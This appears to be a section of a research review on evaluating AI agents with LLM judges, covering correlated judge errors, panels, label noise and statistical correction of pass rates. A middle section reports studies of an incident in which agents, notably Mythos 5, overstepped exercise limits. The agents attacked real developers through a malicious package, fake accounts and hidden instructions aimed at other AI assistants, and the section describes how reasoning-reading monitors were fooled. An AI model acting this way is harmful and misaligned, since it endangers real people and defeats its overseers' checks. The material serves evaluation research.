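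*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found that large groups of models fail together more often than their pairwise correlations suggest. In the study, 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, answered 330 mathematics problems, and programs graded the answers. All 67 models were wrong on 17 problems, or 5.2%, while a standard statistical model based on the pairwise correlations predicted 2.1%. Voting could not have produced a correct answer to any of those 17 problems, because no model gave one. The 5.2% estimate is imprecise because it rests on only 17 problems, and its margin of error runs from 3.0% to 8.1%. The study also tested models on solving problems rather than judging solutions.

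Chen also compared two versions of the same 79 science questions. In the multiple-choice version, every question was answered correctly by at least one model. When the models had to write their own answers, they all got the same 10 questions wrong. Lucky guesses are one likely reason for the difference, since a large group will usually include a model that picks the right option by chance. Lucky guesses also make it less likely that every judge on a pass-or-fail panel is wrong, but a single correct vote doesn't change the majority's verdict.

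*SoK* (2026), a paper on economic infrastructure for AI agents, proves that panel size alone cannot guarantee a low error rate. For example, if all the judges copy a single verdict on a share φ of items and decide independently on the rest, every pair of judges has correlation φ. The panel is then wrong at least φ × e of the time, where e is the judges' average error rate, however many judges it has. With Kohli's MNLI figures, a correlation of 0.391 and an average error rate of 0.325, that minimum is about 13%.

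### When a panel beats its best member

In 2024, Verga and colleagues made the best-known case for panels. By Kohli's account, they found that a panel of smaller models from different families did better than a single large judge across six datasets. Kohli argues that the two results are compatible because the earlier work compared panels with the average judge, and averaging removes individual quirks, so a panel can beat the average judge and still lose to the best one.

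The difference matters less to a team that doesn't know which judge is best. Kohli used the reference labels to identify the best judge, which varied from test to test. A team without labels may pick a poor judge, and using a panel protects against the worst choices. Labels for a few hundred runs would probably be more useful than extra judges, because the team could also use them to measure each judge's error rates.

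A panel with few effective votes can still outperform a single judge. *SynthAVE* (2026) describes a system that uses 21 judge configurations to label e-commerce data, some of which differed only in their prompts. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.36, which gives about 2.6 effective votes, almost the same as in Kohli's tests. The panel was still more accurate than every individual judge.

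Differences in accuracy among panel members may explain the different outcomes. Chen formed all 455 possible three-model panels from 15 models. On average, the majority vote was 10 points less accurate than the best member on a harder set of questions and 2 points less accurate on an easier one, because weaker models outvoted stronger ones. When Chen used only models of similar accuracy, three different models beat three answers from the best model by an average of 2.7 points. The advantage was smaller and not statistically significant on mathematics problems, where the models' errors were more alike.

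*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) cites an evaluation of a paediatric decision-support system in which panels of several models agreed with physicians no more closely than the best single judge did. The judges agreed with one another more than with the physicians. Rao and Callison-Burch found the same pattern on graded criteria.

Discussing a case before voting may help judges correct errors, but it can also lead them all to the wrong answer. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, a weak judge became much more accurate when paired with a strong one. Qwen3-4B debating with GLM-5.1 reached 89.7% accuracy on LLMBar, but GLM-5.1 alone scored 90.0%, so the debate was no more accurate than the stronger judge by itself. The software also substituted a default verdict whenever it could not read a reply, and it did not record how often this happened, so some of the apparent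 improvement may not have come from the discussion.

### Judges from another family

Using a judge from a different model family can avoid self-preference and may reduce shared errors. The first benefit is better supported. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had models from four open families judge one another's answers in 9,312 comparisons. To separate favouritism from quality, they held the family of the answer fixed and compared the verdicts of different judges. All four families favoured their own answers, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Changing which families were on the panel altered the outcome of 18.5% of the pairings, compared with a panel that represented all families equally. However, these judges were weak, and reversed 55.4% of their verdicts when the two answers swapped positions.

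Judges do not always favor models from their own family. *Mind the Gap* (2026), which presents an agent system that maintains documentation, scored the system with a panel of three judges from other families and used a fourth, from the agent's own family, as a check. The fourth judge marked more of the agent's statements correct than the panel did (279 against 245), but also far more incorrect (164 against 57). In 192 comparisons of usefulness, the panel alone preferred the agent's work 48 times, and the fourth judge alone preferred it 4 times. Excluding same-family judges from the panel was still a sensible precaution, because these results could not be known beforehand.

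Using judges from different model families reduces shared errors much more in some tests than in others. In *SynthAVE*, the average correlation between judges' errors was 0.53 within families and 0.34 between them. Two judges from one family would be worth 1.31 independent votes, and two from different families 1.49. In Kohli's MNLI test, the correlation was about 0.44 within families and 0.39 between them, so choosing the second judge from a different family would raise the value of the pair only from 1.39 votes to 1.44.

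The three most closely correlated pairs in that test were all between models from different companies: Claude and Gemini (0.60), GPT-4o and Claude (0.59), and Mistral and DeepSeek (0.56). When Kohli kept only the best judge from each of the seven families, the effective number of votes fell from 2.18 to 1.93. He suggests that the most accurate judges make their remaining errors on the same hard items. A team that wants independent judges therefore has to measure error correlations on its own task, because having different developers is a poor guide to independence.

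### Bad labels and hard items

Error correlations are measured against reference labels, and a wrong label makes every judge that gave the right answer look wrong. A small share of wrong labels can therefore greatly raise the measured correlation. Suppose two judges grade runs as pass or fail, each truly errs on 5% of them, and their errors are independent. If 5% of the labels are also wrong, each judge appears to err on 9.5% of runs. Both appear to err on 4.75%, mostly the runs with wrong labels. The measured correlation is (0.0475 − 0.095²) / (0.095 × 0.905), or 0.45, although the true correlation is 0. Nine such judges would appear to cast about two effective votes.

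Even a modest share of faulty labels could therefore distort the RewardBench result, where the judges were accurate and φ was 0.44. The MNLI result is less vulnerable. In the same simple model, about a quarter of the items would need wrong labels to produce both its correlation of 0.39 and its average error rate of 32.5%. Many MNLI items are ambiguous, but Kohli found that the nine judges still amounted to only 2.67 effective votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed.

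Judges' errors will also be correlated if some items are hard for all of them, even when the judges err independently on each item. Kohli tested for this by sorting items by level of human disagreement and recalculating what an independent panel would achieve at each level. Difficulty explained 6.8% of the gap on MNLI with three levels and 13.5% with ten. But human disagreement is an imperfect measure of what is hard for models. An item that is easy for people but hard for every model would count as easy, and its errors would remain in the unexplained part of the gap.

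Correlations between forecasting errors can be misleading without such a control. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. But when an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction. The human figures also come from other research, so some of the gap could be due to differences between the questions.

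The cause of a genuine shared error affects the remedy, though the panel passes the bad run whatever the cause. If one developer's models make the same error, a judge from another developer may help. If the item is hard for every model, resolving it takes a person or new evidence.

### Shared errors on agent runs

Few researchers have measured shared errors on agent runs. Most of the figures above come from short texts, and Kohli's judges are older models. High agreement between judges on transcripts is easier to find. In *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026), for example, a Qwen and a Gemini judge scored 2,070 runs, and their average scores for each agent set-up correlated at 0.95 to 0.99 on three measures. Those correlations would be equally high if both judges overrated the same set-ups.

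*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) is the closest match to Kohli's question. It tests one set of fixed rules and four LLM judges as gates that approve or block an agent's actions, using 1,119 labelled actions. If two gates fail independently, their miss rates multiply, so two gates that each miss 10% of bad actions would together miss 1%. Such a pair counts as two layers. Two LLM judges were worth only about 1.2 to 1.4 layers, while the rules and a judge together were worth 1.9 to 2.1. At 1.3 layers, the two gates in the example would miss about 5% of bad actions.

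A rule and a judge therefore seem to complement each other better than two judges do, which supports the mixed scoring described earlier. The study detected no link between the errors of rules and judges, but this does not establish that they are independent. The study also covered only one set of rules, and another set could fail on the same actions as a judge.

*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) tested recent LLM judges on the work of coding and customer-service agents. In the coding test, three judges read code changes by 35 agents for 250 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, without seeing the test results or the transcripts. For the typical agent, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash each accepted 66% of the changes that failed the tests, and GPT-6 Sol accepted 40%. Li then used the verdicts to estimate the difference in success rate between two versions of an agent, for 20 such pairs. On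 average, the estimates were off by 2.9 points with GPT-5 mini, 3.3 with Gemini 3.5 Flash and 5.1 with GPT-6 Sol. A majority vote of the three was off by 4.3 points, worse than GPT-5 mini or Gemini 3.5 Flash alone. Averaging the judges' stated probabilities reduced the error to 3.0 points, still no better than GPT-5 mini alone.

The opposite happened on τ-bench, where four judges read whole conversations, including the tool calls. On the retail tasks, the benchmark's own scoring put Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine points ahead of GPT-4o. Three judges gave Claude a larger lead, between 11 and 21 points, while the fourth, GPT-6 Sol, put GPT-4o almost 18 points ahead. When Li counted a run as a success only if at least three of the four judges passed it, the gap was within half a point of the benchmark's.

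GPT-6 Sol had reversed the order partly because the shop's policy forbids an agent to call a tool and write to the customer in the same turn. Claude broke this rule in every conversation, and GPT-4o broke it much less often. The benchmark checks only the final database, so it ignores the rule. GPT-6 Sol applied a stricter standard than the other scorers. This offset their leniency by chance, so it isn't a reason to trust a panel. Li chose the voting rule after seeing the results, and counting ties as passes would have overstated Claude's lead by eight points.

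Judges can also share a bias for or against particular agents. Li reanalysed the web-agent runs collected by Lù and colleagues, using the verdicts of 15 scorers (14 LLM judges and the benchmarks' official rules). All 15 passed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's failed runs more often than other agents' failed runs on the same tasks, by five points on average, and passed Llama 3.3's less often. A vote among these scorers would not remove the biases they share.

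Some of the judges' shared errors may be faults in the tests. Li used GPT-5.5 to review a sample of the disputed code changes, with access to the official fix and the tests. It agreed with the judges on 23% of the changes that failed the tests but that at least two judges passed, and on 49% of the changes that passed the tests but that most judges rejected. When the judges and the tests all agreed, it disputed their verdict in only about 3% of cases. But GPT-5.5 is from the same company as two of the three judges and may make the same mistakes, and no engineer had checked its verdicts.

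*JuryProbe* (2026) proposes treating agreement among judges as evidence only when testing has shown that they don't miss the same errors. The method tests a panel on false claims and measures how often the judges accept the same ones. Where that rate is high, the panel's approval triggers a check against source material. For the refund agent, a shop could plant runs in which the agent promises $160 and see whether every judge passes them. If they all do, a unanimous pass doesn't show whether the agent made that promise, and the shop needs a person or a better check to find out.

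## Scoring harmful and deceptive behaviour

A capability test measures whether an agent achieved something, and the achievement usually leaves a result that a program can check. A safety evaluation is often also meant to establish what the agent knew, why it acted and whether it tried to deceive anyone. Any evidence on those points is in the agent's messages and recorded reasoning. When there are thousands of long transcripts, an LLM judge usually reads them.

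### One attack, two kinds of question

In July 2026, UK AISI ran a cybersecurity exercise in which agents with internet access had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network. UK AISI reported that in 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Nine of those were among the 43 runs by Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

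In the most serious run, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, in which malicious code is planted in software that the real target is expected to install. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model submitted the code to a stranger's open-source project, created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, and tried to trick other AI coding assistants with hidden instructions. The maintainer rejected the code, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

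An evaluator could ask two kinds of question about this run:

| A program can check | Someone has to read |
|---|---|
| Did the agent create accounts on an outside website? | Did it use them to deceive the maintainer? |
| Did it submit code to a project that was not a permitted target? | Does the description of the code conceal what it does? |
| Did it act again after a message ruling the project out of bounds? | Did it understand that it might harm a real person? |

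The questions on the left suit the mandatory checks described earlier, although these catch only actions that someone thought to forbid.

Some benchmarks score an agent's intent separately from whether it completes the action. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) studied agents that change with experience. On RiOSWorld, a safety benchmark for agents that operate a computer, it used a GPT-4o judge to assess whether an agent intended something unsafe, and fixed rules to check whether the agent completed the unsafe action. An agent can intend harm but lack the skill to carry it out, so a low completion rate may reflect poor skill more than safety.

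An agent's refusal rate and the success rate of attacks on it can also change by different amounts. After a coding agent had built up a memory of past strategies, the share of harmful requests it refused fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, while the share of successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Reporting only one of these figures would mislead readers about how much the agent had changed.

### Judges in simulated worlds

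Petri, an open-source auditing tool that Anthropic introduced in October 2025, tests agents in environments that a language model simulates. This model, called the auditor, works from a short description of a scenario and writes the result of each tool call. The tools aren't connected to a real server or website, so a program has no final state to compare with a correct one. A program can still search the agent's calls, but their results exist only as text the auditor wrote.

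*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes how UK AISI used its own version of Petri to test whether the July attack was a one-off. UK AISI placed agents in 100 simulated exercises where earlier attempts had failed and the internet seemed to be reachable. The auditor could return to an earlier point in a run and correct its mistakes, and it had simple tools for tasks it got wrong, such as computing hashes (short fingerprints of files). LLM judges graded the results, using prompts that researchers had revised repeatedly and validated with human review.

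In the October results that Järviniemi and colleagues report, Claude Opus 5 graded every output. It was also the auditor and one of the eight models tested.

| Agent's model | Developer | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 300 | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 500 | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 1% |
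| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 300 | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 500 | 0% |

Five of the eight models come from the judge's own developer. Favouritism can't explain the main finding, because one of those five had the worst result. It is a bigger concern for the low scores, because Opus 5's 1% represents about five runs and Mythos 5.1's 0.3% represents one. If the judge missed even a handful of attacks by related models, their rates would change noticeably.

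The judge flagged none of the 800 runs by Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5, which suggests a false-alarm rate below about 0.4% on harmless runs like these. At a rate of 1%, it should have flagged about eight. This result doesn't show whether the judge misses attacks, because a judge that missed every attack would also have flagged none.

Souly and colleagues had reported similar rates a month earlier, 29% for GPT-6 Astra and 6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A note beside those figures says the runs were classified by manual analysis, but according to the methods section, LLM judges did all the grading. If people did classify the runs behind the September figures, the similar October figures support the judge's overall rates but do not show that it classified each run correctly.

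A judge that works on one model's transcripts may fail on another's. GPT-6 Astra's recorded reasoning is terse and often ungrammatical. When Souly and colleagues ran their tools on whole transcripts, the tools sometimes missed the model's statements that the environment was simulated, so the researchers began assessing each message and block of reasoning separately. They also found that some of the flaws GPT-6 Astra reported in the simulation did not exist. For example, it described a hash as fake because it was 63 characters long, but the hash had the correct 64, which a program can check by counting.

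Some low scores have causes other than the judge. Opus 4.8 hit its text-length limit in 153 of 200 runs, so it might have attacked more often with a higher limit. Newer Anthropic models were also much more likely than Mythos 5 to suspect that the exercise was testing their alignment (whether they act as intended), so Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell whether the newer models would behave better outside a test.

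Shao and colleagues also used one of the tested models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, as a judge. It and a human judge assessed seven models whose memory contained shortcuts that had earned good feedback. In one example, a service agent has learned to associate refunds with happy customers and starts offering refunds nobody requested. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the model most prone to such shortcuts, so self-preference did not hide its failures. The AISI table lacks the safeguard of a human judge for individual runs, unless reviewers checked them all.

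### Replaying the incident

To find out why Mythos 5 had attacked, Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the July run from just before the model submitted the malicious code. Each replay began with a summary of the work so far, which long-running agents commonly use when the full record gets too big. The researchers added up to 16 clarifications to the summary, such as a statement that the maintainer was outside the exercise. A simulator then supplied tool results for up to 50 turns.

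The researchers ran 225 replays for each of ten models. Opus 5 sorted the replays into five categories, which the researchers merged into two, and 42% counted as continuing the attack. This includes replays in which the agent only prepared a further attack, so the rate depends on how the researchers grouped the categories as well as on the judge's accuracy. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every replay that contained all 16 clarifications. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still continued in 3 of 25 replays.

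It is harder to establish whether the models understood the harm. In the replays where they attacked, between 11% and 57% of the transcripts, depending on the model, contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people. The absence of such reasoning doesn't necessarily mean that a model hadn't considered the harm. The researchers also interrupted the task to ask the models directly, and six of the seven often attacked in circumstances where they had said that doing so would harm a real person.

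The wording of the question also affected the result. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between what Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 said and what they did. Even if a judge interpreted every answer correctly, the evaluation would still lead to two different conclusions about what the models understood, depending on the wording.

Järviniemi and colleagues had firmer criteria for bad arguments. They compiled 15 invalid reasons that models had given for believing that the maintainer was simulated, explained why each was invalid, and had a classifier look for them in the models' answers. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a file in the maintainer's project, containing instructions for Anthropic's coding assistant, as a sign that the target was planted, but many human developers keep such a file. As with human-written nuggets, people set the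 criteria and a model applied them. The classifier could not count kinds of bad arguments that were missing from the list.

Anthropic scored replays similarly in a September 2026 report on four other incidents, in which Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity evaluations. Researchers edited a transcript, let the model continue from there, and used an LLM grader to decide whether the model still took the harmful action. They designed the graders and read outputs that the graders had flagged, but there were too many to check all of them by hand. The rates from both organisations' replays therefore depend on LLM judges' decisions.

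Anthropic is most confident in comparisons between conditions and advises more caution about absolute rates from a single grader. This fits the earlier formula, because errors that are equally common in both conditions shrink the difference between them but do not reverse it.

One of Anthropic's comparisons shows a difference too large for ordinary grading errors to explain. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when a reminder of which systems were permitted targets came immediately before its next action, in 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier, and in none without a reminder.

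Other comparisons are less reliable because an edit can change how a transcript reads. In one experiment, adding evidence that the internet was real raised the share of replays in which Mythos 5 acknowledged that its target might be real from about 11% to 88%. The model still acted outside the exercise in roughly 45% of replays. A grader that treated doubt as a sign of caution could be more lenient toward the edited transcripts. Using separate graders for the action and the acknowledgement is safer, especially since the two changed independently in this experiment.

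### When the agent's reasoning persuades the judge

Recorded reasoning is often the best evidence of intent, but it can mislead. Anthropic tested monitors that read reasoning after a run ends and found that they would have missed its own Mythos 5 incident. In that run, the agent uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed, and 15 outside computers installed it. The agent kept describing the internet as a simulation, which led the monitors to conclude that nobody was being harmed.

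People made a similar mistake. In July, Anthropic stated that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the exercise. Anthropic withdrew the claim after further experiments and wrote that it should not have relied solely on what Claude said it believed. A human label for intent can therefore be wrong for the same reason as an LLM judge's, and agreement between them would not reveal the error.

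One experiment suggests that removing the agent's reasoning can help a judge even when it is the same model as the agent. During the incident, Mythos 5 clearly recognised evidence of the real internet in about 1% of its actions. Anthropic then showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool result without the rest of the transcript, and they classed 79% of the results as likely to come from real systems. The agent's failure to recognise that the systems were real came largely from what it had already written and done, so a judge that receives the tool results without that history may avoid the same mistake.

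Järviniemi and colleagues used this approach to check whether Mythos 5 had received new evidence during 25 replays that would justify its growing insistence that the maintainer was simulated. Opus 5 read the tool calls and results but none of the agent's messages or reasoning. It found that the evidence pointed against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 replays, was neutral in 6 and supported a link in 1.

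A judge that sees the evidence without the agent's reasoning can decide what the evidence supported, but it cannot show whether the agent lied, because that depends on how what the agent told someone differed from what it had reason to believe. An evaluator could first have one judge assess the evidence without the reasoning, then have a second judge read the full transcript and compare the agent's statements with the first judge's findings.

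### Scoring values through actions

Another approach is to define in advance which visible actions count as signs of a motive. *Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) does this for the values that guide agents' choices. Its 4,335 tasks, set in 394 simulated environments, each bring two values into conflict without mentioning them in the instructions. Each task comes with two example runs, one favouring each value, that mark the points where an agent's behaviour would show its preference.

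A language model turns these points into rubric items, and psychologists proofread each rubric and rewrite unsound items. The items cover what the agent paid attention to, how it interpreted the evidence and what it did. An LLM judge then scores the agent's run 0, 1 or 2 on each item. Each score has a description of the behaviour that earns it, so the judge has to match actions to descriptions instead of guessing the agent's motive.

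For each value, the task score is

A = R × Σ(w × y) / (2 × Σw)

where *y* is the judge's score on an item, *w* is the item's weight and *R* sets the scale. Suppose a value has three items with weights 1, 1 and 2, and the agent earns 2, 1 and 0 points. The score is 3/8 of the maximum. If a lenient judge gives 1 point instead of 0 on the last item, the score rises to 5/8.

Dong and colleagues also record which of the two values scored higher in each task and use the results to rank the values. Leniency affects this comparison less, since a judge that overscores both values equally does not change their order. The ranking can still be wrong if the judge detects one value more easily than the other. For instance, care for others tends to appear in an agent's words, while respect for privacy may mean leaving a file unopened.

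The benchmark's average scores for 14 models ranged only from 5.94 to 6.27 on one set of moral values. Dong and colleagues take this as a sign that agents share similar values. But a judge that often chose the middle score would also produce similar averages, so the psychologists' judgments of individual runs matter more to this conclusion than their work on the rubrics.

### Ten harmful runs in ten thousand

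In the replays, harmful behaviour was common. In ordinary use it should be rare, and the same judge then produces much less reliable flags. Suppose 10 of 10,000 transcripts are truly harmful. A judge catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Harmless | 100 | 9,890 | 9,990 |
| Total | 109 | 9,891 | 10,000 |

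Only 9 of the 109 flags, about 8%, are correct. A team that reported the share of flagged transcripts as the rate of harmful behaviour would report 1.09% when the true rate is 0.1%. With the same judge and a true rate of 42%, as in the replays, almost 99% of the flags would be correct.

Human review corrects most of this error. If people read the 109 flagged transcripts and classify each one correctly, they remove the 100 false alarms and get a rate of 0.09%, close to the true rate. They also learn what triggers the false alarms and can rewrite the judge's prompt. Reviewers need to read the transcript itself, because the judge's explanation may be as mistaken as its flag. UK AISI's *Transect* (2026), which introduces software for examining long runs, advises reviewers to inspect the supporting passages and how the automated analysis was produced.

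Reviewing the flagged transcripts cannot recover the tenth harmful one, because the judge did not flag it. Reviewers also cannot tell from the number of flags how many harmful transcripts the judge missed. If it caught only half of them, it would raise 105 flags instead of 109, and reviewers would confirm five harmful transcripts with no sign that five more existed. A second judge from the same model family is unlikely to find many of the missed transcripts, because related models often make the same errors.

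Reading a random sample of the unflagged transcripts is unbiased but inefficient when harm is this rare. A team that read 500 of the 9,891 would have a 5% chance of finding the one harmful run. Finding nothing would still be compatible with almost 60 missed cases, at the 95% confidence level.

Real searches are larger. After the July incident, UK AISI scanned around 40,000 past transcripts for similar behaviour, iTnews reported. At a 1% false-alarm rate, a scan of that size would produce about 400 false flags.

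Anthropic's search initially missed an incident because of how it selected transcripts. The first scan covered roughly 141,000 transcripts in which Anthropic thought Claude might have had internet access, and it found three incidents. But the automated search that selected those transcripts had overlooked another set in which Claude also had access. Anthropic discovered the omission while gathering transcripts for METR. The overlooked set contained a fourth incident, which more careful review of the first scan's flags could not have uncovered.

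Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for review. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. This is encouraging, but four cases are a small test, because a search that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four about one time in sixteen.

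Even a perfect search can find only behaviour that has occurred. Anthropic had described milder forms of the same faults in the system cards published with its models, but found no sign of misalignment this severe in its audits before release. It had never tested its models on a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no solution within the permitted limits. Its audits now include one.

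## Checking and correcting a judge with human labels

Most teams that label some of the transcripts a judge has scored use the labels only to report how often the judge agrees with people. The labels can also correct an agent's score if there are enough of them and they come from that agent's runs.

### What a validation study measures

In a typical study, experts label 50 to 100 runs and the team reports raw agreement and Cohen's kappa. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) did this for phone agents that must infer or ask for details the user left out. In 97 of 100 runs, its judge, Claude Sonnet 5, agreed with the human labels on whether the agent had succeeded, with a kappa of 0.94. Two annotators split the runs, 50 each, so the study doesn't show how often two people would have agreed on the same run.

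*MM-ToolSandBox* has a stronger design. Three experts labelled the same 100 runs without seeing any judge's verdict, and any two of them agreed on about 89% of the runs. The developers took the majority vote as the reference label, which made 44 runs successes, and compared four judges with it:

| Judge | Agreement | Kappa | Failures wrongly passed | Successes wrongly failed | Runs passed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
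| Qwen 3.5-397B | 87% | 0.74 | 18% | 7% | 51% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 86% | 0.71 | 4% | 27% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 84% | 0.68 | 16% | 16% | 46% |
| GPT-5.4 | 80% | 0.58 | 4% | 41% | 28% |

Qwen and Sonnet agreed with the human labels almost equally often but tended to make opposite errors. Sonnet passed only 2 of the 56 failures and rejected 12 of the 44 successes, while Qwen passed 10 failures and rejected 3 successes. The developers chose Sonnet as their default because it rarely passed a failed run. Gemini agreed with the labels less often than either, but its pass rate was closest to the human one because its 9 false passes and 7 false fails nearly cancelled out.

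A sample of 100 runs also leaves a lot of uncertainty. If a judge and the experts agree on 95 of them, the 95% confidence interval for their true rate of agreement is about 89% to 98%. The separate error rates are less certain because each depends on only part of the sample. Sonnet passed 2 of the 56 failed runs, which is compatible with a true false-pass rate of 1% to 12%. It failed 12 of the 44 successful runs, which is compatible with a true false-fail rate of 16% to 42%. Labelling several criteria per run produces more verdicts, but a judge that misreads a run may get several of them wrong at once, so the extra verdicts add less information than the same number from separate runs would.

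A team can also make its judge look better by choosing the judge or the runs after seeing the labels. In *EvidenceAgentBench*, a benchmark for agents that search the medical literature, Gumus (2026) plans a study that rules this out. Gumus has already fixed the set of 52 answers that physicians will grade and published the rule for choosing the main judge. The physicians will not know which model wrote an answer or how any judge graded it.

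### Agreement on rankings and on verdicts

Developers often defend a judge by showing that it ranks systems much as people do. *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment* (Clarke and Dietz, 2024) re-examines one such result from the TREC search evaluation. Across 75 search systems, the rankings from human labels and from the UMBRELA judge had a Kendall's tau of 0.89. Among the 20 best systems, tau was only 0.51, so people and the judge ordered 24% of the pairs differently.

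The weak systems raised the overall figure because almost any scorer can tell a weak system from a strong one. The 75 systems form 2,775 pairs. Only 190 (7%) are between two of the top 20, but the two tau values imply that these pairs contain about 30% of all the disagreements. A developer who wants to know whether a new system beats the best existing ones depends on the judge for these comparisons.

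People had judged only 27 queries, so chance may explain some of the disagreement near the top. Chance is less likely to explain why one system ranked fifth with UMBRELA's labels but 28th with human labels. Clarke's team had built that system to exploit automatic judging.

*Limitations of Automatic Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (2024) found a similar pattern using correlations that give more weight to the top of the ranking. But a high tau doesn't always depend on including weak systems. When Li and colleagues repeated their comparison on a subset of high-priority systems, tau hardly changed. Reporting tau for the leading systems beside the overall figure would show readers whether the agreement holds among those systems.

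A judge can rank agents perfectly and still give them the wrong scores. Three of the judges in *MM-ToolSandBox* ranked the agents almost identically, with rank correlations of 0.95 to 0.99, but they reported success rates of 35%, 40% and 47% for the agent built on Qwen 3.5-27B. *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods* (2025) describes the same pattern in search, where LLM judges often reach a tau above 0.85 but give higher grades than people do.

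High agreement on verdicts doesn't guarantee the right ranking. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) works out the worst case. A judge that grades 95% of each agent's runs correctly can score one agent five points too high, if all its errors there are false passes, and another five points too low, if they are all false fails. Without further information, the judge can reliably order only agents more than ten points apart.

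Gumus found a milder version of this problem. Two judges from different model families agreed on 94% of decisions about individual criteria, but their disagreements changed the ranking of the agents. Most of the disagreements were about the penalty for citing an irrelevant source, which subtracts four points from an answer when most criteria are worth only one or two.

### Correcting a pass rate

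With enough labels, a team can estimate the agent's true success rate from the judge's pass rate. Let *p* be the true success rate and *q* the share of runs the judge passes. The true-positive rate, TPR, is the share of successes that the judge passes, and the true-negative rate, TNR, is the share of failures that it rejects.

In these terms, the earlier formula for the score that an imperfect scorer gives an agent becomes

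q = p(TPR + TNR − 1) + 1 − TNR

and solving for *p* gives the correction:

p = (q + TNR − 1) / (TPR + TNR − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges and adds a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in both the judged runs and the human labels.

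In *MM-ToolSandBox*, for example, the default judge, Sonnet, has a TPR of 32/44, or 0.727, and a TNR of 54/56, or 0.964, when checked against the human labels. On the full benchmark of 258 tasks, it passed 48.8% of the runs by the agent built on Claude 4.5 Opus. The corrected success rate is (0.488 + 0.964 − 1) / (0.727 + 0.964 − 1), or about 65%. The same calculation leaves the weakest agent, built on Qwen 3.5-4B, at its published 12%. A strict judge wrongly rejects more runs from agents that succeed more often, so the correction widens the gap between these two agents from 37 points to 54.

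Whether a judge overstates or understates an agent's success rate therefore depends on the agent's true success rate as well as the judge's error rates. In an example from Lee and colleagues, a judge that wrongly passes 30% of failures and wrongly fails 10% of successes overstates any true success rate below 75% and understates any above it.

The corrected 65% is imprecise, with an interval of about 52% to 84% under the method proposed by Lee and colleagues. Almost two-thirds of the variance comes from having only 44 labelled successes, so having the judge grade thousands more runs would barely narrow the interval. The calculation also assumes that the judge errs equally often on every agent, but the labelled sample contained only 20 runs from each of five agent set-ups and none from the weakest agent.

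How many labels a team needs depends heavily on the case. Lee and colleagues describe a judge with a TPR of 0.9 and a TNR of 0.7 that passes 30% of runs, where about 200 labels are enough for an interval narrower than ten points. That case is unusually favourable. The judge would pass 30% of runs even if every run had failed, so the corrected success rate is zero and the interval can't extend below zero. If the same judge grades an agent that succeeds half the time, the variance formula implies that the team needs about 640 labels.

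The correction also fails when the judge is poor. Its denominator, TPR + TNR − 1, is Youden's J, a measure of test quality that equals 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. At a J of 0.1, a two-point error in the judged pass rate becomes a 20-point error in the corrected rate.

### Two agents with the same score

Suppose a judge scores two agents, passing 60% of each agent's runs and 90% of each agent's successes. It passes 20% of agent A's failures but 40% of agent B's, because it shares some of B's errors. For instance, the judge and B may misread the shop's policy on final-sale goods in the same way.

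| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Judge's pass rate (q) | 60% | 60% |
| Successes passed (TPR) | 90% | 90% |
| Failures rejected (TNR) | 80% | 60% |
| Correction | 0.4 / 0.7 | 0.2 / 0.5 |
| True success rate | 57% | 40% |

Both agents get the same score from the judge, but one is 17 percentage points better. A team that pooled its labels and used a TNR of 70% for both agents would correct both scores to 50%. This would remove some of the judge's average leniency but none of its bias toward one agent, so each combination of judge and agent needs its own error rates.

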